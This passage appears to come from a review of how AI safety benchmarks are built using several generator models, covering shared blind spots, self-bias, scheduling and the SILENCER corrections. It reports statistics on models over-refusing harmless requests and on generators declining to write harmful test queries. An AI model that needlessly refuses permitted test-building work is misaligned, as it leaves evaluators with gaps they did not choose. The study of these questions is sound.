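Most of the range in GPT-5.6-luna's scenarios came from the templates. When Soleimani removed the prescribed ranges, the model kept writing the same fairly mild recession. The average shortfall dropped to 2.20 points, the overall standard deviation fell from 1.48 to 0.63, and the model labelled 95% of the crises "severe" and none "contained".

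This study is unusually relevant because writing a scenario to a template resembles writing a test query more closely than answering a question does. However, it compares a 2026 model with a much smaller one from 2024. Two leading models from different developers might both behave like GPT-5.6-luna, in which case neither would cover what the other misses.

### Refusals as gaps in coverage

Refusals can also leave gaps in safety tests. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and a request to write a harmful test query can look like one. If the generator declines, the test will lack queries on the topics where a bad reply would do the most damage.

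Refusal rates depend heavily on the topic. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) measured how often models failed to comply with requests in 14 categories of harm. Across all models, the rate was 47% for specialised advice, but about 95% for violent crimes, 92% for sex-related crimes and 91% for suicide and self-harm.

Refusal rates depend on both the model and the test set. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of the requests in OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, while Baichuan2-7B refused 5.6%. On XSTest, which also tests for needless refusals, both models refused fewer than 5%. A model that seems permissive on one set may not be permissive on another.

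If generators refuse to write queries about the same sensitive topics, their query sets will have overlapping gaps. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which tests models that read images as well as text, found that the same categories drew the strongest refusals across almost all model families.

All these rates count refusals to answer queries, but models do write harmful queries when the purpose is clear. For *The Safety Operator* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 200 pairs of prompts, each with one harmful and one harmless request on the same subject. The instructions cast the model as a safety researcher building a benchmark and set quotas for ten categories, including weapons and self-harm. For *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026), GPT-4 and Gemini both wrote requests that a model would plausibly refuse, and the researchers mixed the two models' output to vary the phrasing and level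 of detail. We can't tell from a full quota how often the generator declined along the way, or whether it made its queries milder than the builder intended.

Refusals do turn up in generated data. *SynthDetoxM* (2025), a set of toxic sentences paired with cleaned-up versions, had to train a separate classifier to remove them. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training safety filters, had too few refusals because older models such as Mistral-7B-v0.1 complied with so many harmful requests. It added 5,200 examples from another model, Gemma-2-27B, which had been told to decline. Gemma supplied what the older models had left out, but in replies rather than queries, and only because the researchers had noticed the gap and asked for refusals.

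It would help builders to know how often each generator declines to write queries on each topic. No such count seems to have been published, but builders could easily keep their own. The effect of refusals depends on whether generators decline the same categories. In the 600-query design, if two of the four generators decline a category, the category still has six of its 12 queries, but all from the more permissive models. A target's scores on the four generators' queries are then no longer comparable. If all four decline, the category is empty, and adding a fifth cautious generator won't help.

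Softened queries are harder to catch than refusals because they still count towards the quota. A generator asked for a message from someone who intends harm might instead write one from a worried friend, and a filter that checks only the topic would accept it.

### Similar answers from different models

The best-known evidence that different models give similar answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which studied open-ended requests such as writing a motto or describing a product. The researchers collected 50 answers to each of 100 requests from each of 25 models. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and compared the embeddings on a scale where 1 means identical. Answers to the same request averaged 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models, while answers paired at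 random scored 0.1 to 0.2. The researchers warn that combining several models may not produce real diversity.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that this comparison makes the models look more alike than they are. Two answers to the same request share a subject and usually a format, so they score as similar even if their ideas differ. Using the original study's data, Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. One might therefore expect a similarity of 0.71 between two models that had different ideas about the same subject.

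Some similarity remains after this correction. When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, 61.2% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas. Fifteen newer models repeated themselves about as much as the original models, with an average similarity of 0.805.

Another of Jiang and colleagues' measures compares the models more directly. They pooled all 1,250 answers to a request, picked out the 50 that were most alike and counted how many models had written them. On average, about 8 had. The number would be 1 if each model kept to its own ideas, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if it made no difference which model was writing. So the models' answers overlap a good deal, but the models aren't interchangeable.

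Counting the ideas is a better way to judge coverage. Schaeffer and colleagues asked the 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had Claude Fable 5 label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. Yet the answers contained 37 different comparisons, 26 of which appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. Five models gave most of these answers.

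This suggests that generators agree most on the first idea they produce. Someone building a test set might therefore get hazards other than the oversized breaker by asking one generator for twenty different electrical hazards, but might not by asking four generators for one query each. It would also help explain why Alharbi and colleagues, who asked for whole sets of questions, found real differences between models.

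Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, compared seven models from seven developers with 102 people. In one task, respondents listed creative uses for everyday objects, such as a fork or a hammer. They measured variability as 1 minus the similarity between two respondents' lists. The average was 0.459 for the models and 0.738 for the people. Counting only one-word answers, which removes most differences in phrasing, raised the averages to 0.708 and 0.850.

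Wenger and Kenett also tested whether models from the same family are less varied than unrelated ones. Five Llama models scored 0.441 and the unrelated models 0.445. The sample is too small to rule out a modest difference, and the wrong options that Qwen models wrote suggest that family matters for some tasks. But if query writing resembles this task, a builder may gain little variety by choosing models from different developers.

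Later work has mostly found the same pattern. In *IDEAFix* (2026), varied prompts made individual ideas more novel, but ideas from different models still clustered around digital technology. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) found that every model's factual claims about 155 topics were less diverse than those from a modest web search. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) attributes such similarity to overlapping web data, similar designs and similar training. Any new generator built the same way would probably share some of these gaps.

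### Shared mistakes

Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, which would account for part of the agreement.

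Sharing a developer raised agreement between models by only about 2 percentage points on these questions, and by about 7 on a larger dataset of 349 models. Accuracy had a stronger effect among the 71 models. The more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even if different companies had built them. A builder who takes the best model from each of four developers may therefore be choosing generators with unusually similar weaknesses.

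These are mistakes in answering questions, but some of them should also affect which questions the models write. If none of the generators has learned that a repair is dangerous, none will write a query that catches models recommending it, except by accident.

Kim and colleagues also ran a hiring simulation that closely resembles the coverage arithmetic. Each firm used a language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms and unrelated rankings, an applicant's chance of getting no interview would be 0.75 to the 20th power, or 0.3%. When the firms used a mixture of real models, about 20% of applicants got no interview, which is about 60 times the rate expected under independence. Some of them may have been unsuitable for the job, just as some topics may be so obscure that any writer would miss them.

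### Where real generators fall

Nobody seems to have measured the equivalent figure for safety queries, the share of relevant topics that every generator misses. The available evidence suggests that it lies between 2.7% and 30%. A share of 2.7% would require generators with no habits in common, but the six models' mathematics problems show that shared habits can be very strong. A share of 30% would mean that a second generator never adds a topic, which is hard to reconcile with the differences that Alharbi and colleagues found on broad subjects.

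How much the models' questions differ probably varies within a single test. Adding more models will barely shrink the gap in types of query that every generator neglects or refuses to write. A second generator is more likely to help with less obvious examples of a familiar risk, especially if the builder asks each generator for a long list. Until someone measures the overlap on safety topics, a builder shouldn't assume the 2.7% figure applies to them, and should name in the generation prompt any topic the test must cover.

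## How do benchmark builders rotate models and wordings in practice?

Most safety benchmarks that list several generator models split the queries about equally among them. They differ in how they assign queries to models and how they handle refusals. Either choice can undo some of the mixing without anyone noticing.

### Three ways to assign the work

*Round-robin* assignment cycles through the generators in order, sending the first request to model A, the second to model B, and so on until it returns to A. *Random* assignment picks a generator at random for each request. A *fully crossed* design, such as the 600-query one, sends every request to every generator.

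Random assignment can't systematically line up with the order of the requests, but it gives generators uneven numbers of queries. If a program assigned the 600 queries at random, each generator would write 150 on average, with a standard deviation of about 11. The unevenness matters more within a category. Each category has only 12 queries, so there is about a 13% chance that at least one of the four generators writes none of them. About six of the 50 categories would therefore be missing a generator.

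Full crossing leaves no such gaps, but the work multiplies quickly. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) used it to vary the standing instructions given to target models, not the generators. It crossed eight families of instructions with three levels of clarity and three variants, for a total of 72 configurations. With 3,370 test items per configuration, each target has to produce 242,640 replies. Because of the cost, the researchers tested three frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, on samples of only about 30 requests from one of their benchmarks. A builder who crosses generators has to produce the queries only once, but every target must answer each extra query, and every reply must be scored.

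### 150,000 value pairs, three generators

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for gaps and contradictions in model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how their models should behave. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and asked a generator to write a user query that brings the two values in a pair into conflict. In one query, a user wants a punchy paragraph telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. The assistant has to choose between doing the task as asked and serving the business well.

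These first versions tended to be neutral, so a second prompt asked for two more, each strongly favouring one of the values. For a pair such as safety and self-reliance, a neutral query might ask whether to replace a breaker or hire an electrician. A version that favours self-reliance might come from someone who is tired of paying for ten-minute jobs and just wants the steps. This tripled the count to about 450,000. The researchers then removed refusals and incomplete outputs, which made up less than 9% of the total, leaving more than 410,000 queries.

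Zhang and colleagues split the query writing about equally among Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 because they had noticed that different models wrote in distinct styles and favoured different topics. They used only models that reason before answering, which wrote harder queries and kept closer to the two values.

Two of the three generators are Claude models, so about two-thirds of the queries come from one family, and the list of values also comes from conversations with Claude. The scheme therefore reduces dependence on a single model more than dependence on a single developer. All three generators were also among the 12 targets, and Claude 4 Opus wrote the scales on which the researchers placed each target's reply. Self-bias in the usual sense matters less here, because the study mainly looked for queries on which the targets disagreed and did not rank the targets by safety,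 but a generator can still influence which queries look contentious.

The researchers then removed near-duplicates. They converted each query into an embedding, picked one query at random, and kept adding whichever query lay farthest from all those already chosen. They stopped when the next query would fall within 0.4 of a chosen one, which left about 300,000. They based the cutoff on how similar pairs of queries looked at various distances. The appendix uses the same pair of questions about crime statistics as its example for both 0.5 and 0.3, so at least one label is probably a mistake.

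For the main analysis, a second version of this procedure gave extra weight to queries on which the targets disagreed, leaving 43,960 queries with high disagreement across all 12 models. Neither procedure keeps each generator's share at a third. If the targets disagreed more on o3's queries, for instance, those queries would make up more of the final set. The appendix measures the diversity of the pooled queries but does not compare the generators, so it is unknown how much each generator contributed to the final set, or whether the topic differences that prompted the rotation made the set broader.

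### Nine models taking turns

*EduGuardBench* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests language models that play teachers. It has 2,636 multiple-choice questions about good and bad teaching, and 801 adversarial prompts. Each adversarial prompt gives the model a teacher's persona with a mistaken belief, and then a student's request that a responsible teacher would refuse.

People wrote the first examples, and nine models from six developers expanded them:

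- OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3
- Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro
- Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus
- Meta's Llama 4
- Alibaba's Qwen3-235B
- DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1

The models took turns in a fixed order. If one failed to produce a valid output, the next model took over the task (*failover*).

The generation prompts varied as well. For each multiple-choice question, a script randomly chose which of the five options would be correct, and the generator had to write a new scenario and options to fit. This prevents the generator from favouring one position for the right answer, but it can't guarantee that the options marked correct are good teaching. Reviewers with expertise in teaching and safety checked that, rewrote unclear items and removed weak ones. The final check was translation between English and Chinese and back.

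The turn-taking probably did much less for the adversarial prompts, because models rotated between tasks and a few tasks produced most of these prompts. Of the 801 prompts, 676 belong to four blocks, one for each broad area of harm. For each block, a single instruction asked for 13 teacher personas and 13 student requests, and a program paired every persona with every request, making 13 × 13 = 169 prompts. Both lists came in one reply, so each block seems to come from one model. If so, at most four of the nine models supplied 84% of the adversarial prompts, apart from any rewriting by the reviewers. Those 676 prompts also contain only 4 × 26 = 104 separately written pieces of text. The other 125 prompts, on academic cheating, came from repeated requests, so the queue had more chances to spread them across models.

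Jiang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 as a generator, a target and the only judge. They chose it as judge because its judgments agreed best with human labels. It did not favor its own replies to the adversarial prompts, which scored far worse than those of Claude 3.7, the safest target.

### Other safety sets with several generators

*CASTLE* (Jia, Lan and colleagues, 2026) presents 92,908 scenarios in Chinese and English about risks to students, such as overwhelming academic pressure. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote them in rotation so that no one model's style, habits and hidden assumptions would shape the benchmark too much.

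The judging in *CASTLE* was less varied. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored all the replies in the main evaluation, including its own, and came first of 18 targets with 2.42 out of 5 in Chinese and 2.02 in English. The researchers had a good reason to choose it, since its scores had a correlation of 0.83 with those of human experts, compared with 0.72 for GPT-4o. It may well deserve first place, but averaging the two judges' scores would have reduced the risk of self-preference while lowering the correlation only to 0.79.

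*SafeDialBench* (2025) used three models to build conversations that try to draw out unsafe replies. Its builders reasoned that a single model has conversational habits that limit the kinds of attack it produces. They compared the mixture with each model alone, using 600 conversations each time, and found that the mixture's vocabulary was slightly more varied.

*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a set of Japanese conversations about medical safety, also drew its questions from several model families. Unusually, its builders checked how the tested models did on questions from their own family, and the Claude models did worse on those questions.

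### Variety from a single developer

Many builders get their variety from the generation prompt and keep the writing with one developer's models. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) is a safety benchmark that tracks new government regulation and adds risks as they appear. Its first update expanded the list from 314 risks to 335. OpenAI's models do nearly all the work:

1. GPT-5.4-mini writes eight candidate prompts for each risk, with a randomly chosen persona added to its instructions each time.
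2. GPT-5.4 criticises each candidate, and GPT-5.4-mini rewrites it once or twice in response.
3. A person picks the best five, or the program simply keeps the first five.
4. GPT-5.4-mini adds an opening that appeals to authority, to make the request harder to refuse.
5. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-plus translates the prompts into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese.
6. GPT-5.4-mini judges the targets' replies.

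The instructions require the generator and the critic to minimise any change that a persona makes beyond sentence structure, so a nurse and a truck driver should phrase the same request differently. Variety in the situations has to come from a separate instruction to make each new prompt differ from the earlier ones, and the same model follows that instruction every time.

To compare the new prompts with the 2024 version of the benchmark, the researchers ran 14 targets on the English prompts of both, using the same judge. Scores range from 0 (the target always complied) to 1 (it always refused). On average, they were 0.06 lower on the new prompts. The table shows six of the targets, ordered by their scores on the new prompts.

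| Target | 2024 prompts | New prompts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.91 | +0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.64 | +0.03 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | 0.62 | −0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.56 | −0.02 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.69 | 0.49 | −0.20 |
| Mistral Large | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both sets. Filters outside the models blocked every new prompt, so those scores don't measure the models' own behavior. Without these two, the average drop is 0.07.

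The 2024 scores don't really support the claim in *AIR-BENCH Live* that the new prompts are hardest on the more compliant models. Kimi K2 was among the safest targets on the old prompts but had one of the largest drops, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which complied more often, barely changed.

The order of the targets changed too. DeepSeek V3.2 was 0.11 ahead of GPT-4o on the old prompts and 0.07 behind it on the new ones, which OpenAI's models wrote. This reversal is consistent with generator bias, but Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also lost only 0.02, and they have no known tie to the generator. The new prompts also differ from the old ones in realism, and half of them include the appeal to authority. Only a parallel set of prompts from another developer's model could separate these explanations.

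HumanAgencyBench uses only GPT-4.1 as its generator and varies the prompts by randomly drawing three sample queries and one of 78 sentences of social context. Sturgeon and colleagues wrote between five and ten sample queries for each behaviour. Five samples allow 10 × 78 = 780 different prompts, because there are ten ways to choose three of them, and ten samples allow 120 × 78 = 9,360. For a behaviour with only five samples, each prompt must have been used about four times on average to produce 3,000 candidates.

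*o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used ASTRAL, a tool that spreads its test queries evenly over 14 safety categories and a range of writing styles and persuasion techniques. This varies the wording more systematically than random personas, which can miss a style by chance. But ASTRAL generates the queries with OpenAI's models, and the study used them to compare an OpenAI model with a competitor's.

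### Alternatives to changing the generator

A builder can also limit how much the generator decides. *SOMA*, the human-movement benchmark, did this with templates and a filter. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to select a stretch of existing video annotations before writing a question about it. Four models from different developers, including Gemini, then tried to answer the 3,928 candidate questions without the video, and *SOMA* dropped the 45.9% that at least two of them got right. Human review and editing brought the final set to 1,632 questions.

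This filter is strict but imperfect. Each question has four options, so even if all four models had guessed at random, the filter would have removed about 26% of the questions, including some good ones. It also keeps questions that only Gemini can answer from the text alone, although such questions give the generator an advantage.

Another precaution is to use different model families for the generator and the judge. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) recommends this for tests of hiring software, in which one model writes invented CVs and another scores and ranks them. If both models came from the same family, a preference for familiar writing could be mistaken for a bias in the ranking. The split is easy to arrange and needs only two models, but it doesn't widen coverage because one model still writes all the test material.

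Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, rotated the models they used to tune their questions. GPT-5-mini wrote each question in versions that differ only in the user's sex, race or religion, such as a request from a male or female founder for help with splitting shares in a company. A tuning model answered each version three times, GPT-5-mini scored how unfairly the answers differed, and the program kept and reworked the questions that drew the most bias. Using a single tuning model would have tailored the questions to that model's weaknesses, so the researchers repeated the process with five, including small Claude, Gemini and GPT models, and left all five out of the final evaluation.

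Target models' results did not differ significantly between questions tuned on their own family and questions tuned on other families. This suggests that tuning didn't favor models from the same family, but it doesn't test the influence of GPT-5-mini, which wrote every question. GPT-5, from the same family as GPT-5-mini, showed the least bias overall.

### When models and wordings move in step

When a builder rotates models and prompts together, a round-robin schedule can give each model the same prompt every time. Suppose four models, A to D, take turns while the generation prompt alternates between a homeowner and a landlord. A and C will always write as the homeowner, and B and D as the landlord. With three models, each model switches roles on every pass.

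| Query | Four models | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, homeowner | A, homeowner |
| 2 | B, landlord | B, landlord |
| 3 | C, homeowner | C, homeowner |
| 4 | D, landlord | A, landlord |
| 5 | A, homeowner | B, homeowner |
| 6 | B, landlord | C, landlord |

The four-model schedule covers only four of the eight possible combinations, however many queries it produces. If targets do worse on B's queries than on A's, the cause could be the model or the landlord. The three-model schedule covers all six combinations in six queries. In general, two cycles reach every combination only if their lengths have no common divisor larger than 1, so three prompts work with four models but not with nine.

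Models can get locked to topics in the same way. *CASTLE* rotated its four models across 15 domains of risk. If a schedule gives each domain to a single model, a low score in one domain could come from the topic or from the model that wrote the queries. A schedule that moves to the next model and the next domain with every query covers all 60 combinations, because 4 and 15 share no divisor larger than 1.

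Rotating three models and two prompts can still miss some combinations once the categories rotate too. If a program also steps through 50 categories one query at a time, every odd-numbered category gets the homeowner prompt and every even-numbered one gets the landlord prompt, because 50 is divisible by two. A safer method is to list every combination of category, model and prompt, shuffle the list, and work through it. If the money runs out halfway, the missing combinations are then a random selection.

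### When refusals pass to the next model

Failover to another model changes the mix of generators when the first model refuses a task, but it is harmless when the failure is unrelated to the topic, such as a dropped connection. *EduGuardBench* counts "content violations" as failures alongside technical errors, so a sensitive task that one model refuses passes to other models until one completes it.

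Under this rule, the queue moves on after every attempt, successful or not, so over time each model gets the same number of attempts. Its share of the finished queries therefore depends on how often it accepts. Suppose a builder wants 400 queries about self-harm from four generators that refuse 90%, 80%, 60% and 10% of such requests. These rates are invented. The table compares failover with discarding refusals, as Zhang and colleagues did.

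| Generator | Refusal rate | Planned | Refusals discarded | Failover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100 | 10 | 25 |
| B | 80% | 100 | 20 | 50 |
| C | 60% | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| D | 10% | 100 | 90 | 225 |
| Total | | 400 | 160 | 400 |

Model D writes 56% of the queries whether refusals are discarded or passed to another model. Discarding them at least leaves a visible shortage, whereas failover fills the quota and hides the problem. On a harmless topic the same four models would write 100 queries each, so the benchmark could look balanced overall even though one permissive model writes most of the queries in the most sensitive categories. Any advantage that models related to D have on its queries would be greatest in those categories.

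Zhang and colleagues report that dangerous biological and chemical scenarios are underrepresented in their set because safety measures blocked many of the requests to write them. This shortage isn't visible in the overall loss of less than 9%, which averages over a huge number of harmless topics.

Some builders deliberately choose permissive generators. *SafetyFlow*, an automated system for building safety benchmarks, prompts uncensored models to produce harmful text, so anyone who reads its method knows where the queries came from. With failover, even the builder may not know unless the program records which model wrote each query and which models had already refused to write it.

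To keep the mix of models even, a builder can handle technical errors and refusals differently. After a technical error, the program can retry the same model or move on to the next. After a refusal, it can give the same model a fuller explanation of the test's purpose and cap how many queries any one model writes per category. If the cautious models still refuse, people can write the remaining queries, or the builder can leave those slots empty and report how many there are.

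## How far does mixing generators cancel the advantage of each?

Mixing dilutes each generator's advantage but doesn't cancel it. If three generators each write a third of a test, a model that does unusually well on its own queries has that advantage on only a third of the test. Mixing doesn't reduce biases that all three share. *SILENCER* provides the most detailed measurements, and dilution alone accounts for nearly all of the fall in self-bias that it attributes to equal mixing.

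### What each generator keeps

An *outsider* is a target that wrote none of the queries. A generator's remaining advantage over an outsider is roughly

> remaining advantage = the generator's share of the queries × its self-bias

Suppose each of three generators has a relative self-bias of 0.12 and writes a third of the test. Each keeps a relative advantage of 0.12 ÷ 3 = 0.04. If an outsider scores 60%, an equally good generator scores about 62.4%, which could easily put it ahead in a close ranking.

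If the three generators have equal self-biases, they gain equally and their order relative to one another is fair. Otherwise, some unfairness remains between them too. For example, a generator with a self-bias of 0.12 keeps an advantage of 0.04 and one with 0.03 keeps 0.01, a gap of 0.03.

Mixing generators reduces a model's advantage less in categories where that model wrote a larger share of the queries. In the earlier failover example, one permissive model wrote 56% of the self-harm queries. With a self-bias of 0.12, it would keep an advantage of 0.067 (0.56 × 0.12) in that category, even if it wrote only a quarter of the whole test.

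Two models from the same family may also keep more of their advantage if they are two of the three generators. If each model gains half as much from the other's queries as from its own, each keeps 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06. If each gains equally from both, each keeps 0.08, or two-thirds of the advantage it would have had as the only generator.

Models from different developers can still be related. In the larger dataset that Kim and colleagues studied, sharing a base architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by about 8 percentage points, slightly more than sharing a developer did. The seven generators in *SILENCER* come from four lineages, because two are OpenAI models and three have ties to Alibaba's Qwen, including one that carries DeepSeek's name.

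### Three corrections before mixing

Yuan and colleagues were concerned that in a simple mixture, each question would still carry its author's bias. *SILENCER* therefore corrects the questions before combining them, with one step for each of the three sources of self-bias it identified:

1. **Pooled attributes.** Each generator lists ways in which questions could vary, such as topic, and possible values for each, such as sports. It then reads every generator's list, merges the useful entries into its own, and writes questions from random combinations of them.
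2. **Cross-paraphrase.** This is the random rewording step described earlier. The draw includes the author, so with three generators about a third of the questions go back to the model that wrote them.
3. **Label calibration.** Every generator answers the reworded question. The author then compares the answers and the reasoning behind them, and settles the answer key.

Pooling the lists could also help coverage. If only one generator lists bathroom heaters as an electrical hazard, the others can write queries about them too. A hazard that no generator lists will still be missing.

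### Weighting by agreement

The last step is to decide how many questions to take from each generator's test. Ideally, tests with less self-bias would contribute more questions, but measuring self-bias requires a human-annotated benchmark, which a builder often doesn't have. *SILENCER* uses the combined test as a substitute for that benchmark.

Let x(i, j) be the relative performance of model i on the test that model j wrote, and let w(j) be the weight of that test. With T generators, the procedure is:

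1. Set every weight to 1/T.
2. Calculate each model's weighted average, m(i) = w(1)·x(i, 1) + … + w(T)·x(i, T).
3. For each test j, calculate c(j), the correlation between the models' scores on that test and their averages m.
4. Replace any negative c(j) with zero, add 0.000001, and divide by the total so that the new weights sum to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the weights stop changing.
6. Draw questions at random from each test in proportion to its weight.

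In symbols, the update in step 4 is

> new w(j) = [max(0, c(j)) + ε] ÷ Σₖ [max(0, c(k)) + ε], where ε = 0.000001

A test gets more weight when its scores for the generators are close to those of the whole pool. Yuan and colleagues also tried weighting each test by the accuracy of the generator that wrote it, and by the inverse of that generator's estimated self-bias. The inverse of the weight correlated with true self-bias at 0.861 for agreement with the pool, 0.530 for estimated self-bias and 0.343 for accuracy.

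### The results

The table shows average self-bias and the correlation between targets' scores on the generated test and their scores on the human-annotated one. BenchMaker, the method from *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, generated all the questions.

| Version | Self-bias, mathematics | Correlation, mathematics | Self-bias, language understanding | Correlation, language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
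| No corrections, one generator | 0.1205 | 0.786 | 0.0802 | 0.682 |
| Pooled attributes only | 0.1179 | 0.789 | 0.0748 | 0.691 |
| Cross-paraphrase only | 0.1074 | 0.795 | 0.0759 | 0.684 |
| Label calibration only | 0.1109 | 0.830 | 0.0583 | 0.706 |
| All three corrections | 0.1002 | 0.837 | 0.0517 | 0.715 |
| Corrections and equal mixing | 0.0218 | 0.922 | 0.0076 | 0.795 |
| Corrections and weighted mixing | 0.0140 | 0.939 | 0.0011 | 0.834 |

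In mathematics, the three corrections together removed only about a sixth of the self-bias. Equal mixing then cut the remainder by almost four-fifths, and weighting reduced it a little more. The pattern was the same in commonsense reasoning, where self-bias fell from 0.1102 to 0.0934 with the corrections, 0.0178 with equal mixing and 0.0053 with weighting.

Label calibration reduced self-bias in mathematics surprisingly little, given that wrong labels were the largest source of that bias. One likely reason is that the model that wrote the questions still sets the final answer key. The share of correct answers in the key rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%, and for Gemini 2.0 Flash it fell slightly. Calibration improved the correlation with the human benchmark more, and was the most useful single correction for it on every task.

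The full procedure uses about 30% more tokens, the units of text that developers charge for. If a query otherwise costs half a cent, a 600-query test would cost $3.90 instead of $3.00.

It's less clear how much of the procedure would carry over to safety testing. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* notes that *SILENCER*'s remedies target tasks with verifiable answers. Without an answer key to calibrate, a builder could still pool attributes, mix generators and paraphrase. Of these three steps, only mixing had a large effect on self-bias.

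### Most of the improvement is dilution

Most builders who rotate generators mix the queries without *SILENCER*'s corrections, a condition the paper does not test. The paper reports a "naive ensemble", but its results closely match those of the version with corrections and equal weights, so "naive" seems to refer only to the equal weights.

*SILENCER*'s results can still be compared with simple dilution, which is the self-bias after corrections (0.1002) divided by the number of generators. The next table gives the measured self-bias for three to seven generators. The paper doesn't name the task, but the averages match its mathematics results. The last two columns are calculations that don't appear in the paper.

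| Generators | Equal mixing | Weighted mixing | Simple dilution | Adjusted dilution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.029 |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| 6 | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.011 |
| 7 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.009 |

Equal mixing appears to reduce self-bias more than dilution alone would, and the gap grows with the number of generators. Most of this gap comes from how self-bias is measured, rather than from the generators' biases cancelling one another. Self-bias compares a model with the average of a group of reference models, drawn from a pool of 16 that includes all seven generators. When more models in the pool have helped write the test, more of them benefit from it, which raises the average each generator is compared with.

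The adjusted column allows for this. If T of the 16 models wrote the test, the measured self-bias is a generator's advantage over outsiders multiplied by (1 − T/16). For one generator, an advantage of 0.107 gives 0.107 × 15/16 = 0.100, the measured figure. With seven generators, each one's advantage over an outsider is 0.107 ÷ 7 = 0.015, but the measured self-bias is 0.015 × 9/16 = 0.009. If all 16 models wrote equal shares and were equally biased, the measured self-bias would be zero.

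The adjusted figures are within 0.002 of the measured ones, so equal mixing has about the effect that dilution predicts. With seven generators mixed equally, a model outside the generator pool has a disadvantage of about 0.015, nearly twice the measured 0.008. Yuan and colleagues' description of the final self-bias as near zero therefore understates the disadvantage for such a model.

Weighting the generators helps little when there are only three, because each weight depends on a correlation across just three scores. The correlation between the inverse of the weights and true self-bias was 0.453 with three generators and 0.948 with seven. A builder with three generators can therefore give them equal shares with almost no loss.

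The same reasoning gives an estimate for mixing without corrections. Dividing the original 0.1205 by three gives 0.040, compared with 0.033 for corrected questions. So a builder who only mixes should get most of the reduction.

Unlike mixing generators, writing more questions doesn't reduce self-bias. When Yuan and colleagues increased the test from 50 questions per subtask to 100 and then 200, self-bias under equal mixing stayed at about 0.021. A longer test makes each score more precise but doesn't remove the part that comes from bias.

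### The limit set by shared bias

A generator can also skew the scores of targets that had no part in writing the test. For example, it might write too many long word problems, which would lower the score of a target that handles them badly. Mixing corrects this only if the other generators don't also write too many.

Suppose each generator's test overrates or underrates targets by amounts with a standard deviation of s, and the errors of any two generators have a correlation of r. The variance of the average error of T generators comes from adding up every pairing of errors and dividing by T². Each of the T errors paired with itself contributes s², and each of the T(T − 1) other pairings contributes r·s²:

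> variance of the average = [T·s² + T(T − 1)·r·s²] ÷ T² = s²[r + (1 − r)/T]

As T grows, the second term approaches zero and the first stays the same, so the variance never falls below r·s². The table gives the variance for r = 0 and r = 0.5, with the standard deviation in brackets for s = 5 percentage points.

| Correlation between generators | 1 generator | 3 generators | 7 generators | Limit |
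|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | s² (5.0) | 0.33 s² (2.9) | 0.14 s² (1.9) | 0 (0) |
| r = 0.5 | s² (5.0) | 0.67 s² (4.1) | 0.57 s² (3.8) | 0.50 s² (3.5) |

If the generators' errors are unrelated, going from three generators to seven reduces the typical error by one point. If half of the error variance is shared, the same change reduces it by only 0.3 points, and adding any number of generators beyond seven would reduce it by less than another 0.3.

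Nobody seems to have measured r for generators directly, but the correlations in *SILENCER* allow a rough estimate. If the human benchmark is treated as the truth and each generated test as the truth plus an unrelated error, the correlation between the two is 1/√(1 + v), where v is the error variance divided by the variance of the true scores. The average corrected mathematics test has a correlation of 0.837, so v is 0.427. An equal mix of three tests has a correlation of 0.909, so v is 0.210, or 49% of the value for a single test. Independent errors would have left 33%. Setting r + (1 − r)/3 equal to 0.49 gives an r of about 0.24.

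The results for four to seven generators give almost the same answer. The middle column below uses r = 0.23 throughout.

| Generators | Equal mixing, measured correlation | Equal mixing, calculated with r = 0.23 | Weighted mixing, measured correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.909 | 0.910 | 0.912 |
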